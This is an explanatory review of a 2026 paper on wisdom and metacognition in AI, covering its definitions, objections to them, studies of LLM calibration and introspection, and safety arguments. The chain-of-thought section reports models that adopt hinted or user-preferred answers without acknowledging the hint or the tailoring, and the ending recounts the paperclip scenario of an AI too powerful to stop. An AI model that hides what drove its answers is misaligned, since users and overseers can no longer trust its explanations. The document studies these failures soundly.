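# Johnson, Karimi, Bengio and colleagues on metacognition and wise AI

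## What the authors mean by wisdom

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Imagining and building wise machines* that artificial intelligence (AI) has become smart without becoming wise. In their view, it chiefly lacks metacognition, the ability to monitor and manage one's own reasoning.

The eleven authors include psychologists and AI researchers. Samuel Johnson and Igor Grossmann, the corresponding authors, are psychologists at the University of Waterloo in Canada, and Grossmann specialises in the psychology of wisdom. Tobias Gerstenberg is a psychologist at Stanford, and Nick Chater works on behavioural science at Warwick Business School. The AI researchers include Amir-Hossein Karimi and Kate Larson, also at Waterloo; Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, a pioneer of deep learning; and Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The other authors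 are Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and Iyad Rahwan of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) posted their paper as a preprint in November 2024 and revised it in May and December 2025. *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published the final text as an opinion article in February 2026. The authors rewrote much of the paper between the first and final versions, and softened an early claim that wise AI could be an alternative to aligning AI with particular human values. They ran no experiment of their own. The evidence they cite comes from earlier studies of people and of AI systems, a few of them by members of the same group.

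### Problems that defeat calculation

Johnson and colleagues start with three people most of us would call wise. Willa's children are fighting about money, and she draws on her life experience to explain why they should compromise now and protect their relationship as siblings. Daphne, a world-class cardiologist, consults a junior colleague because he knows more than she does about a patient's history. Ron, a political consultant, plans a campaign by imagining the best outcomes and also by imagining that his candidate has already lost and asking what went wrong. We would not normally call someone wise for solving a tricky integral or writing a beautiful sonnet, and the authors want a definition that explains the difference.

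Johnson, Karimi, Bengio and colleagues define wisdom first by its function, as a suite of abilities for handling intractable problems, meaning problems on which analytic methods such as optimization do not work. Textbook problems have correct answers and come with whatever the student needs to find them. If life were like that, the authors reason, natural selection would have made people into superb statisticians and calculators, and nobody would need wisdom. They think low-level vision comes fairly close to this ideal, but dealing with other people in a changing world does not.

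The 2024 preprint listed seven ways in which a problem can be intractable, and the 2026 text keeps all seven. Two of them concern goals. In an incommensurable problem, the values at stake share no common scale. Willa's children can count the money, but they can't measure getting on with a sister in the same units. In a transformative problem, the choice changes what the chooser wants. People deciding whether to have a child must rely on their current preferences, but as parents they may care about quite different things.

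Four more have to do with probabilities. A problem is radically uncertain when nobody can list the possible outcomes, as with the things that might sink Ron's campaign. It is chaotic when tiny differences at the start grow into large ones later, which is why nobody can say whether it will rain on a given afternoon three months from now. It is non-stationary when the underlying process keeps changing, as when customers' buying habits shift and what a shopkeeper learned last year is no longer true. It is out-of-distribution when it lies far beyond the reasoner's experience, which is where the authors put Daphne's patient.

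The seventh kind, the computationally explosive problem, has a best answer and a known way of reaching it, but that way takes more computation than is feasible. A chess player, for example, could in principle check every continuation to the end of the game. Of the seven kinds, only this one comes close to what "intractable" means in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation problems require.

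A chess position has a right move, but Willa's question may have no right answer. The sonnet is a harder case for the authors than they acknowledge. Nobody writes a good one by optimization, and a poet constantly trades off qualities that can't be measured on a common scale, so writing one would seem to qualify as wisdom if judged by function alone. The authors therefore have to rely mostly on the other half of their definition, which concerns how wise people think, to distinguish wisdom from other abilities.

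### Two levels of strategy

That other half has two levels. Object-level strategies produce candidate answers to the problem. Many are heuristics, rules of thumb that use only a little of the available information. Willa may follow "prioritize family relationships" and Ron "avoid the worst-case scenario". Such rules often work well, partly because they take little effort. They also consider only what matters most, which makes them less prone to overfitting, where a method that uses all the available data can end up fitting the accidents of past cases. Much folk wisdom, such as deference to elders, consists of heuristics that cultures have passed down.

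Besides heuristics, object-level strategies include narrative thinking and decision technologies. In narrative thinking, a person builds a causal story from knowledge and analogies, then uses it to explain a situation, predict what comes next and compare choices. Ron's story of a lost election is an example. Decision technologies are organized procedures, such as the risk-scoring algorithms that Daphne consults as one input among several.

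So people have plenty of strategies, and that is the difficulty. "Look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both sound advice, and they cannot both be followed. Johnson and colleagues therefore put a second, metacognitive level above the first, and they give it three processes to carry out:

- Seeking inputs. Even a simple rule needs information. Ron has to check whether he has the facts his scenarios depend on, and fill the gaps.
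- Resolving conflicts. When strategies disagree, something has to pick between them. Should Daphne trust her own judgment or trust a knowledgeable expert?
- Monitoring outcomes. A strategy can break when conditions change, so somebody has to check that its result makes sense. Willa would think again about her usual advice to compromise if one child were exploiting the other.

People carry out these processes through six strategies, which the authors collectively call perspectival metacognition. Three are mainly about knowledge. Intellectual humility is awareness of what one does and does not know. Scenario flexibility means considering the ways a situation could unfold, and context adaptability means identifying the features that make a situation like or unlike others. The other three involve other people. Epistemic deference is a willingness to defer to someone else's expertise. Perspective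 seeking means drawing on several points of view, and viewpoint balancing means recognizing that interests conflict and trying to integrate them.

The six strategies do not match neatly with the three processes. The authors say that perspective seeking matters for getting inputs, context adaptability for settling conflicts, and viewpoint balancing for one part of monitoring outcomes. But they expect the strategies to work together, and they use Daphne to demonstrate this.

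She begins with her usual object-level strategies, her trained judgment and her risk scores. Then she shows intellectual humility by noticing that she does not understand this patient's symptoms and that her strategies therefore do not suit the case. Next she calls on the junior colleague who knows the patient's history. This is perspective seeking, because she is looking for a new input and perhaps a new strategy. Before accepting his view, she asks whether something unusual about this patient limits how far his expertise applies, using context adaptability to decide between his judgment and her own. Once she is satisfied that his expertise applies, she adopts his view, which is epistemic deference.

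The authors stop there, but by their own scheme Daphne has one check left, which is to ask whether the resulting treatment is medically plausible before anyone acts on it. The story does not involve scenario flexibility or viewpoint balancing, which Ron and Willa illustrate better. Deferring was also not wise in itself. If Daphne had found at the third step that her colleague's knowledge did not bear on the case, the same metacognition would have led her to overrule him.

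### What comes from psychology and what drops out

Most of this is familiar to psychologists, as the authors acknowledge. They take context adaptability and perspective seeking from work on the Berlin Wisdom Model, which treats wisdom as expertise in important and difficult matters of life. The model combines knowledge of human nature with sensitivity to context, the plurality of values and uncertainty. Viewpoint balancing comes from Robert Sternberg's 1998 balance theory, in which a wise person weighs their own interests against those of other people and of society, over both the short and the long term, for the sake of the common good.

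The closest precursor to the 2026 definition is the Common Wisdom Model, which Grossmann and other wisdom researchers put forward in 2020 as a synthesis of the field. *A Common Model is Essential for a Cumulative Science of Wisdom*, their reply to commentators, sets out the model's two components, perspectival metacognition and moral aspirations. The 2026 definition keeps only the first. *Navigating the unknown*, a recent review of wisdom research, has much the same two-level structure, in which folk theories supply candidate strategies and perspectival metacognition regulates their use.

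In this tradition, the goal of reasoning is to see a situation as clearly as possible by comparing rival interpretations of it, rather than to find the one correct answer. Wisdom also involves skills that most people, not just a few sages, show some of the time, for instance when they plan ahead, though everyone is sometimes foolish. This makes wisdom a more reasonable goal for a machine than it might first sound.

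A bigger issue is that Johnson and colleagues' glossary entry for wisdom contains no moral term, even though they concede that metacognition is not all of wisdom and that most models also treat concern for others and the common good as central. To connect their definition to morality, they suggest that putting the common good first may be the most effective way to handle life's difficulties, even for a purely self-interested person, when people deal repeatedly with the same partners or have a reputation to protect. They also cite evidence that people who reason wisely cooperate more. But the argument from self-interest applies only under those conditions, so it gives an agent no reason to put the common good first when it deals with strangers once and unobserved.

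Lees and Young (2020), in *A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind*, raised a problem for the Common Wisdom Model. If perspectival metacognition and moral aspirations are separate components, then someone with plenty of the first and few of the second would be a Machiavellian manipulator. That person is not wise under the 2020 model. Under the 2026 definition, it is hard to see what disqualifies him except perhaps viewpoint balancing, but a skilled manipulator is very good at recognizing other people's interests. Whether he integrates them in the right spirit is a moral question that the definition does not settle.

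### Objections to the definition

Chris Leong's prize-winning essay *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion* suggests that AI laboratories should perhaps aim for runaway gains in wisdom instead of intelligence. He liked the preprint but thought "intractable" was a bit strong for its examples. A cardiologist who sets aside her pride and asks a junior colleague, for instance, has not obviously overcome an intractable problem. Grossmann told him in correspondence that the term was indeed complicated, that the group had debated it for some time because different disciplines favoured different jargon, and that the examples were chiefly meant to show the benefits of metacognition.

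That reply concedes a lot. Her colleague has the information Daphne needs, so her problem is intractable only until she asks him. One can repair the definition by making intractability relative to the reasoner, so that a problem is intractable for Daphne, given what she knows at that moment. This seems sensible, but almost any problem outside a textbook is then intractable for somebody. The authors' claim that AI lacks wisdom would cover many ordinary failures as well as the deep dilemmas that the word "wisdom" suggests.

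Leong also objects that wisdom is often a matter of knowing the right answer without knowing why. Oscar Delaney builds on this idea in *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’*, where he defines wisdom as the ability to form good views about important topics intuitively. His example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Its policy network, which has absorbed vast numbers of games, proposes strong moves almost at once, while a separate search works laboriously through possible continuations. Delaney considers the policy network wise and the search merely smart. He adds that intuitions are easy to state and hard to justify, since the reasons people give for them tend to come afterwards. He therefore concludes that developers should for now build careful reasoners whose work humans can check, and leave wise machines for later.

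Grossmann also answered Leong on this point, writing that most definitions of wisdom in philosophy and the behavioural sciences do not centre on intuition. He said he had evidence from a wide range of countries that most cultures consider it wise to decide mainly by deliberation. He did not name the study, but it is probably the one Grossmann, Rudnev and colleagues (2025) report in *Decision-making preferences for intuition, deliberation, friends or crowds*. They gave six everyday dilemmas to 3,517 adults in 12 countries, including two Indigenous communities, and asked them to choose between personal intuition, private deliberation, advice from friends and the wisdom of a crowd.

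If that is the evidence, it supports him only in part. In every society, people most often preferred self-reliant decisions and considered them the wisest, but Grossmann and colleagues count both intuition and deliberation as self-reliant. They stress the contrast between looking inward and asking others. Their finding therefore fits rather poorly with the 2026 definition, since perspective seeking and epistemic deference are both ways of looking outward. Grossmann does not treat popular opinion as final. In the University of Waterloo's *People disregard advice when making tough decisions*, he says that the wisest moves may come when people share their private reflections with others. He may well be right, but then a survey of what people call wise is not enough to establish what wisdom is or to reject Delaney's view.

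David Manley, a University of Michigan philosopher and a judge of the essay competition Delaney had entered, gave a better reply to Delaney while commenting on a different entry. That entry linked wisdom to know-how that people inherit without fully understanding it. In AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, Manley points out that following inherited practice is only sometimes wise. One arrow-maker might keep to the old method because he knows that it comes from generations of trial and error and that he is unlikely to do better from scratch. Another might copy it out of superstition. Both rely on the same inherited know-how, but only the first is wise, because he understands why relying on it makes sense.

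This fits the two-level scheme. A hunch is an object-level strategy, often an excellent one, and wisdom lies in knowing when to follow it. But part of the objection still holds. An experienced firefighter may sense that it is time to leave a building, and also sense that this feeling should be obeyed, without being able to put either into words. If the judgment about when to follow a hunch can be as inarticulate as the hunch itself, then wisdom in the authors' sense need not come with reasons that others can inspect.

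Lees and Young object that the Common Wisdom Model excludes theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel, from perspectival metacognition. The model restricts perspectival metacognition to reflection on oneself. Lees and Young test this restriction on the model's own example. A man has to catch a train to deliver the rings to a friend's wedding, but he can only get a ticket by stealing one from a distracted and apparently wealthy traveller. On this account, an unwise person applies the rule that stealing is wrong and stops there, while a wiser person also sees that failing to turn up would be disloyal.

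Lees and Young consider how the wiser man might come to think of loyalty. He might imagine how his friend would take it or what a bystander would do in his place, or he might remember how people reacted when he let someone down before. Lees and Young find theory of mind in each of these. The only other possibility is that he learned about loyalty from a book, in which case he is applying a rule, much like the unwise man. They also note that measures of intellectual humility and wisdom correlate strongly with the habit of taking other people's perspectives.

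The 2026 text partly addresses this. Johnson and colleagues now describe perspectival metacognition as coordinating perspectives, "including one's own and others'", so it is no longer restricted to oneself. They place theory of mind on the lower level, as a set of object-level strategies such as imagining oneself in the other person's shoes. Since wisdom comprises both levels, theory of mind is now part of wisdom, though still not part of metacognition. The text does not address accuracy. Lees and Young observe that nearly everyone reads other minds and that people differ mostly in how well they do it, because projection and stereotypes mislead them. None of the six strategies requires understanding the other person correctly, so Willa could conscientiously seek out both children's perspectives and still misread them both.

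Lees and Young also argue that weighing loyalty against theft, as in the train ticket example, is not metacognition, and the 2026 definition does not resolve this objection. A fast-food customer who weighs taste against health is comparing options, and nobody would call that thinking about thinking. The same objection seems to apply to viewpoint balancing and to Willa's advice, which weighs money now against a relationship later. If such weighing counts as metacognition, any system that can weigh one interest against another already has some. Otherwise, viewpoint balancing belongs on the lower level, with theory of mind.

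## Do current AI systems lack metacognition?

Johnson and colleagues focus on generative systems such as large language models (LLMs), which they credit with "rudimentary forms of metacognition". They consider perspectival metacognition, the coordinating of several viewpoints, the "current weak link". In the May 2025 preprint they made a stronger claim, writing that AI systems "particularly struggle with metacognition" and "fail at more complex metacognition". In the 2026 text they wrote that the systems struggle with "this type of metacognition", meaning the wise type.

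The narrower claim is more plausible but harder to check, because almost all the cited evidence concerns questions that have right answers. That evidence still matters, because a system that can't tell when it is wrong about plain facts seems unlikely to be humble about a family quarrel.

Johnson and colleagues cite several studies to show that LLMs have some metacognition. In these studies, models report and partly control their own internal activity, or sort maths problems by the procedure that solves them. In another study they cite, by Ma and colleagues (2025), models judge whether a step in their own reasoning led in the right direction. The models managed this on easier problems, which limits the result because people mostly need to check their steps on hard ones. Johnson and colleagues also point out signs of a deficit. LLMs often invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance, and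 they have a poor grasp of their goals, capabilities and the strength of their evidence.

### Calibration and sensitivity

Researchers usually test metacognition by asking for an answer together with a level of confidence, then checking whether the confidence was deserved. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. To measure it, one groups the answers by confidence level, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy at each level, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to levels with more answers. If n of the N answers carry confidence c, and a share a of those n are right, then:

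calibration error = sum over confidence levels of (n / N) × |c − a|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, states 90% confidence each time, and gets 70 right. Because it always states the same confidence, its calibration error is the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, which is 20 percentage points. If it had stated 70% each time, its calibration would be perfect, but its confidence still wouldn't help a user tell which 30 answers were wrong.

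The second model lacks metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was given higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none, so the model that always gives 70% scores 0.5.

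A model can also be sensitive without being calibrated. If it gives 99% confidence on its 70 right answers and 95% on its 30 wrong ones, it has an AUROC of 1 but a calibration error of about 29 points. Anyone who knows this pattern can correct for it by reading "95%" as "wrong". No such relabelling would separate right answers from wrong ones for the model that always gives 70%. Sensitivity is therefore the better measure of whether a system monitors itself at all.

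Older LLMs often did badly on metacognition. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 166 of 237 questions right. The model gave high confidence ratings to 165 of its correct answers and 67 of its 71 wrong ones.

The information needed to do better was sometimes available. An LLM assigns a probability to each word or word part it might produce next, and researchers can read these probabilities. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compares them with stated confidence on 2,487 questions from American medical exams. Models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 stated confidence above 80% whether or not they were right, while high probabilities were significantly more common on right answers than on wrong ones. *Metacognition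 and Uncertainty Communication* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025), the review that Johnson and colleagues cite for the word "rudimentary", treats stated confidence as the true test, because otherwise an outside observer has inferred the uncertainty. By that standard, these models failed even though their token probabilities contained a usable signal.

### The evidence for a deficit

Johnson and colleagues base their claim that LLMs don't understand their goals and capabilities on *I Think, Therefore I am* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024). That paper introduced a benchmark called AwareBench and tested 13 models on it. One part of the benchmark consists of 100 requests that a text-only chatbot cannot fulfil, such as driving the user to the beach. On average, the models recognized that they couldn't fulfil these requests only 41% of the time. The rate was 25% for ChatGPT and 85% for GPT-4.

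The part about goals is weaker evidence than it sounds. It tests whether a model puts human needs ahead of an AI's supposed interests. Models averaged 89% when one of the options plainly put human needs first, but 48% when the right answer was that none of the options fit. They averaged 24% on open-ended questions, which Li, Huang and colleagues had rewritten with persuasive techniques meant to get around safety training. Low scores here suggest that the models were easy to mislead, which is a different fault from not knowing their goals.

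These results are now out of date. Scores on AwareBench rose with general ability, and Li, Huang and colleagues assumed that an LLM could not look up live information, which many current systems do routinely. A newer test, *AwarenessBench* (2026), better supports the claim that current systems lack metacognition. It covers 18 recent models and 14,381 test items. The best model beats the human average overall, but most models fall well short of people in metacognition and self-awareness.

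Johnson and colleagues also suggest that these failings may be symptoms of a broader "metacognitive myopia". The phrase comes from Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, who argue that LLMs are good at absorbing statistical patterns and nearly blind to where the data came from and whether they are valid. They list five symptoms:

- treating invalid information as if it were true;
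- giving repeated information too much weight;
- neglecting base rates, meaning how common something is to begin with;
- deciding by frequency;
- drawing faulty conclusions from grouped data, for instance by applying a group average to an individual.

They say in their revised text that studies have repeatedly documented the biases behind the first three, while the last two are more exploratory predictions. They ran no experiment and assume that LLMs lack monitoring and control, so the paper offers an explanation of known biases but no independent evidence that metacognition is missing. This assumption is also stronger than anything in the 2026 text, according to which LLMs have some of each ability.

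The most detailed evidence comes from Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*. In five studies between late 2023 and March 2025, people and chatbots predicted American football results and Oscar winners, guessed what sketches showed, and answered two sets of trivia questions. The chatbots often did as well as people, and sometimes better, although Johnson and colleagues cite the paper to show that LLMs struggle to judge the strength of their evidence. The first trivia study had 22 questions with two options each. Calibration error here means the average difference between participants' actual scores and the scores they estimated afterwards.

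| | Right out of 22 | Estimated afterwards | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.5 | 9.7 | 3.7 | 0.50 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.2 | 3.4 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 16.5 | 6.7 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 15.1 | 1.4 | 0.65 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 2.1 | 0.48 |

Haiku is close to the model that always gives 70% confidence, which has good calibration and no sensitivity. Gemini overestimated its score by almost seven questions, but it separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than people did. People's sensitivity was no better than chance, and they estimated that they had scored below 11, the average score from flipping a coin.

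The chatbots also differ widely from one another. Gemini's calibration error is more than four times Sonnet's, so a general statement about how well "AI" judges its own answers omits large differences between models. Both are LLMs, so the difference probably isn't due to something that every LLM lacks.

Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the study, Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, reports that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations after doing the task. This fits the sketching game, in which Gemini predicted it would recognize 10 of 20 sketches, recognized fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had recognized more than 14. But the claim doesn't hold for the trivia study above, where both Claude models' estimates became more accurate after the task and people's did not.

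None of this shows that chatbots have good metacognition. In the last study, which asked about facts nobody could look up about an unnamed university, AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.58 for the chatbots and was 0.52 for people. But poor results from both give little support to the argument that AI lacks something humans have.

### Looking inward

A model can give sensible confidence estimates without examining its internal states, because it has learned that certain kinds of question are hard. Some researchers have therefore asked whether LLMs have privileged access to their own states. In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) define this strictly as the ability to access an internal quantity that an outside observer cannot reliably recover from the model's input and output text.

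They illustrate the point with sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random an LLM's output is. One team reported that an LLM could correctly identify its own temperature. Another team then showed that the model was inferring the temperature from the style of what it had just written. The model reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence, regardless of the real setting, and a different LLM reading the same text guessed just as well.

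The study that Johnson and colleagues cite for control of internal activity has a similar problem. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, borrowed neurofeedback, a method in which people watch a live signal from their own brain and learn to change it. They showed Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models sentences about moral and immoral behaviour, each with a label computed from the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. The models learned to predict the label of a new sentence and improved with more examples, though they stayed well below the accuracy that the activations would in principle allow. The models could also write new sentences that produced activations matching a given label.

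Aoki and colleagues object that a model can do the writing task without access to its internal states. If the examples labelled 1 are all about kindness, the model can write another sentence about kindness, and its activations will change accordingly. They removed this shortcut by making four Llama and Qwen models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score computed from their activations. In the main sentiment test, the activations drifted upwards even when the scores shown to the models were random numbers. Real feedback made a significant difference in some settings, but the effects were small and inconsistent. In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) later tested ten open models with fixed sentences and found small but consistent control in three.

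So the control half of the claim looks weaker than it did when Johnson and colleagues made it, while the monitoring half has held up better. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that directly altered the internal states of Gemma and Llama models and checked whether the models' reports changed too. They often did, which is hard to explain by pattern-matching on the text. Jack Lindsey took a similar approach in his 2025 introspection experiments at Anthropic. He injected the activation pattern for a concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything. Models could sometimes name the concept, even though it appeared nowhere in the conversation and an outside reader could not have inferred it from the text.

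### Declining to answer

A more practical question is whether a model responds "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. One measure is the guess rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model either got wrong or declined to answer.

A guess rate does not directly measure metacognition, though. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes two reasons why an LLM might fail to express uncertainty. It may not recognize that its answer is doubtful, or its training may have taught it to please people by answering anyway. A high guess rate is compatible with either explanation. A low rate is also ambiguous, because a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. Telling discernment from caution would also require knowing how many of the declined questions the model could have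 answered correctly.

### Questions without an answer key

By Johnson and colleagues' own account, a future model could be perfectly calibrated, highly sensitive and always willing to admit ignorance without being wise. They separate metacognition such as monitoring memory and checking reasoning, which improves performance on well-structured tasks, from perspectival metacognition, which people use on "ill-structured, value-laden social problems". Willa's advice to her quarrelling children has no answer key, so there is no accuracy to compare with her confidence, and neither calibration error nor AUROC can be computed.

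The two kinds overlap, since tests of confidence measure part of intellectual humility, but these tests don't measure whether a system looks for other points of view or balances conflicting interests. A model might express uncertainty about dates and capital cities and still treat a contested moral question as if it had one obvious answer. It's also possible that a model that answers trivia questions confidently when it doesn't know the answers would give a fair account of what each of Willa's children stands to lose.

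Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that existing tasks "do not yet capture the richness of everyday intractable problems", so their evidence of a deficit is mostly about the wrong kind of metacognition. The reason they give for calling perspectival metacognition the weak link is that it has received comparatively less research. That justifies studying it more but is weak evidence that machines are bad at it. The claim may well be true, but supporting it would require direct tests, such as the dilemmas psychologists use to score wise reasoning in people.

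AI's recent successes in mathematics don't settle the matter either. Finding a hard proof is computationally explosive, like choosing a chess move, because there are too many candidates to check. The paper lists such problems as intractable, and AI now handles some of them very well. If "smart but not wise" means that AI fails at intractable problems in general, then it is false.

The narrower claim still holds, because a computer program can check whether a proof is valid. When Willa wonders whether her usual advice still makes sense, she has to judge that herself, without an agreed standard. Skill at proofs may not carry over to this kind of judgment. *AwarenessBench* found that progress in reasoning does not necessarily bring progress in awareness, though its results can't show how today's best provers would advise her.

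## How wiser reasoning is meant to make AI reliable and safe

Johnson and colleagues argue that because AI systems lack wisdom, they break down in unfamiliar conditions, explain themselves badly, cooperate poorly and may cause harm. The researchers expect better metacognition to help with all four problems, mainly because it helps people with similar ones. Each expected benefit therefore depends on whether metacognition would help machines as it helps people.

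### Robustness

A system can lack robustness in three ways. An unreliable system gives very different outputs for similar inputs, a biased one errs in a predictable direction, and an inflexible one does worse when its inputs are new.

Even the best models are still unreliable. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. On a stricter score, which requires a model to succeed on all four of four tries, the same five averaged 86%.

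Most of this drop comes from requiring four correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time and errs at random will get four in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). All five models solved every family at least once in four tries, so they seem able to answer these questions but sometimes fail to. The failure rates are probably higher than for easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong.

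A monitor should be good at catching slips like these. Johnson and colleagues imagine one that checks whether it makes sense to use different strategies in similar cases, and that rejects strategies whose results vary too much. But the monitor would need to see the other cases, and a model that answers once has no record of how it would have answered on another run. Developers can supply the comparison by running the model several times and keeping the most common answer, which removes many random slips but isn't wise reasoning.

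Checking also helps less when the model has misread its input. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text and symbols. A model that has missed the steam over a mug may well reason from the same misreading when it checks its answer. A model rechecking its own work often has no new information, whereas Daphne, the cardiologist, got some from her junior colleague.

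The authors want a wise AI to reflect on its training data, notice where samples are sparse, ask for more, and work out what caused any bias. If a parole algorithm is trained on arrest records and police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, people who live there will look more dangerous than they are. Correcting for this requires knowing about the patrols, which aren't in the arrest records. An LLM may have read about biased policing, but it normally can't go back and inspect the data it learned from. The preprint named biased inputs as the main cause of biased outputs only if developers had used high-quality training procedures. The final text drops that condition, although training can also add biases, for instance when people reward answers that flatter them.

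The remedy for inflexibility is to lower one's confidence in unfamiliar situations. In the preprint, Johnson and colleagues gave the example of the 2008 financial crisis, before which banks relied too confidently on models for pricing derivatives. A model that flagged how unusual conditions had become might have saved its owners a lot of money, but it still wouldn't have produced the right price. An AI that recognizes its uncertainty therefore still needs another way to decide. Johnson and colleagues suggest simple heuristics, which can outperform elaborate methods in new conditions, though they also cite a 2025 paper that questions this preference for simplicity.

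### Explanations as observations or as stories

Johnson and colleagues say all theories agree that people need metacognition to justify their decisions. They offer two views of what happens when people justify a decision, without choosing between them.

On the classical view, people explain their decisions by reporting what they observe in their own thinking. Daphne notices that she doesn't know enough, which causes her to call her colleague, and if someone asks why she called, she can truthfully give that reason. An AI that worked the same way would only have to identify the most relevant causes of its decision and report them.

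The other view comes from Nick Chater, one of the eleven authors, who argues that the mind is "flat" and has no hidden depths for introspection to uncover. People see what they have done and infer a reason, much as they would for someone else. That reason is often wrong, but it can be useful because it constrains what they do next. If Daphne says she called her colleague because he knew the patient's history, we can expect her to call him in the next similar case and complain if she doesn't.

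If the classical view is right, better introspection should make an AI's explanations more faithful to what produced its answers. If the mind is flat, the most we can hope for is more useful made-up explanations. The authors cite studies suggesting that current models mostly make up their explanations, even when they write out their reasoning step by step before answering.

Later results are less uniform. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first plain and then with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of them, with individual models ranging from 40% to 90%. These rates depend heavily on how the reasoning is judged. A second way of classifying the same cases gave 83% overall and raised one model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 68% to 99%.

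The type of hint also made a big difference. Models acknowledged 79% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key, 36% of those saying the model itself had given this answer before, and 54% of those citing a Stanford professor's opinion. The last figure is a problem for wise AI, because deferring to experts is one of the six strategies meant to make it wise. If an AI defers without saying so, its user can't tell whether the answer rests on an argument or on someone's authority. Users who see only the final answer may learn even less. In a rough keyword count, Young found a mention of the hint in about 88% of reasoning traces but only 29% of final answers.

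A model working as an agent may also be influenced by emails or files it fetches. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this with 15 models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. In one scenario, a county board has to vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model sees signs of the user's politics in either the user's message or a tool's output. The signs are either a plain summary or raw material such as a browsing history. When an answer matched the user's preference, Gema and colleagues checked whether the reasoning included a decision to tailor it. All 15 models included this less often when the cue came through a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably make them include it more often.

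Some of those answers might have matched the preference anyway. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by counting only cases in which the same model took no firm position without the cue, but they don't test whether the cue caused the answer.

Researchers also disagree about whether leaving out a hint makes an explanation unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that such an explanation can be incomplete but still faithful, since any account in words has to compress what happened inside the network. They sampled many explanations for the same question and measured the chance that at least one mentioned the hint. For one small model and the professor hint, this chance reached about 90% with 16 samples. For hints hidden in formatting or metadata, extra samples made little difference. They also found that a hint could change the answer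 partly through the written reasoning, even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint.

This is a good reason not to call every omission a fabrication, but it does little to reassure a user, who reads one explanation and not sixteen. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) is more encouraging for the classical view. LLMs that had learned to give certain weights to the attributes of their options could report those weights accurately. Training made the reports more accurate, and some of the improvement carried over to other complex decisions. So at least some self-reports seem to track what drives a decision. We don't yet know whether this extends to a decision like "I should defer here".

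### Cooperation

Cooperation requires understanding, communication and commitment. According to Johnson and colleagues, these depend mostly on object-level strategies. For example, people imagine another person's perspective, and even young children judge speakers by their past accuracy and conflicts of interest. Metacognition manages these strategies. People use it to decide what to do when a speaker has a good record but also something to gain, and to judge whether they can follow a long argument well enough to check it. It also involves knowing what the other party is capable of, which an AI could easily misjudge if it assumed that people reason as it does.

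The analogy with people is weakest for commitment. People keep promises partly because breaking them would damage their reputation or make them feel guilty, and others know this. An AI may not feel guilt, and Johnson and colleagues admitted in 2024 that people would find it hard to rely on an AI's emotions as they do on each other's. Thinking carefully about a promise doesn't create a consequence for breaking it. Somebody else would have to impose one, for example through contracts or penalties for the company that runs the system.

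### Everyday failures and wrong goals

The argument about safety covers two different dangers. The main one for now is that systems we rely on don't work, and Johnson and colleagues mention a shoddy surgical robot, incompetent tax advice and a biased parole algorithm. The case for metacognition is convincing here, and it doesn't require anyone to settle a deep question about values. A tax program with well-calibrated confidence would identify which parts of a return to pass to an accountant. A good model of its own abilities would help it anticipate mistakes, and constant monitoring would help it recognize risky moments.

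The other danger is a powerful AI with the wrong goal. In a parable by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI built to make paper clips turns the whole Earth into paper clips and kills everyone in its way. Unlike the tax program, this AI does its task very well, but the result is one nobody wanted. The parable combines two worries. Goals that people fix in advance are likely to be wrong or to go out of date, and a powerful AI that pursued them aggressively could be hard to stop.

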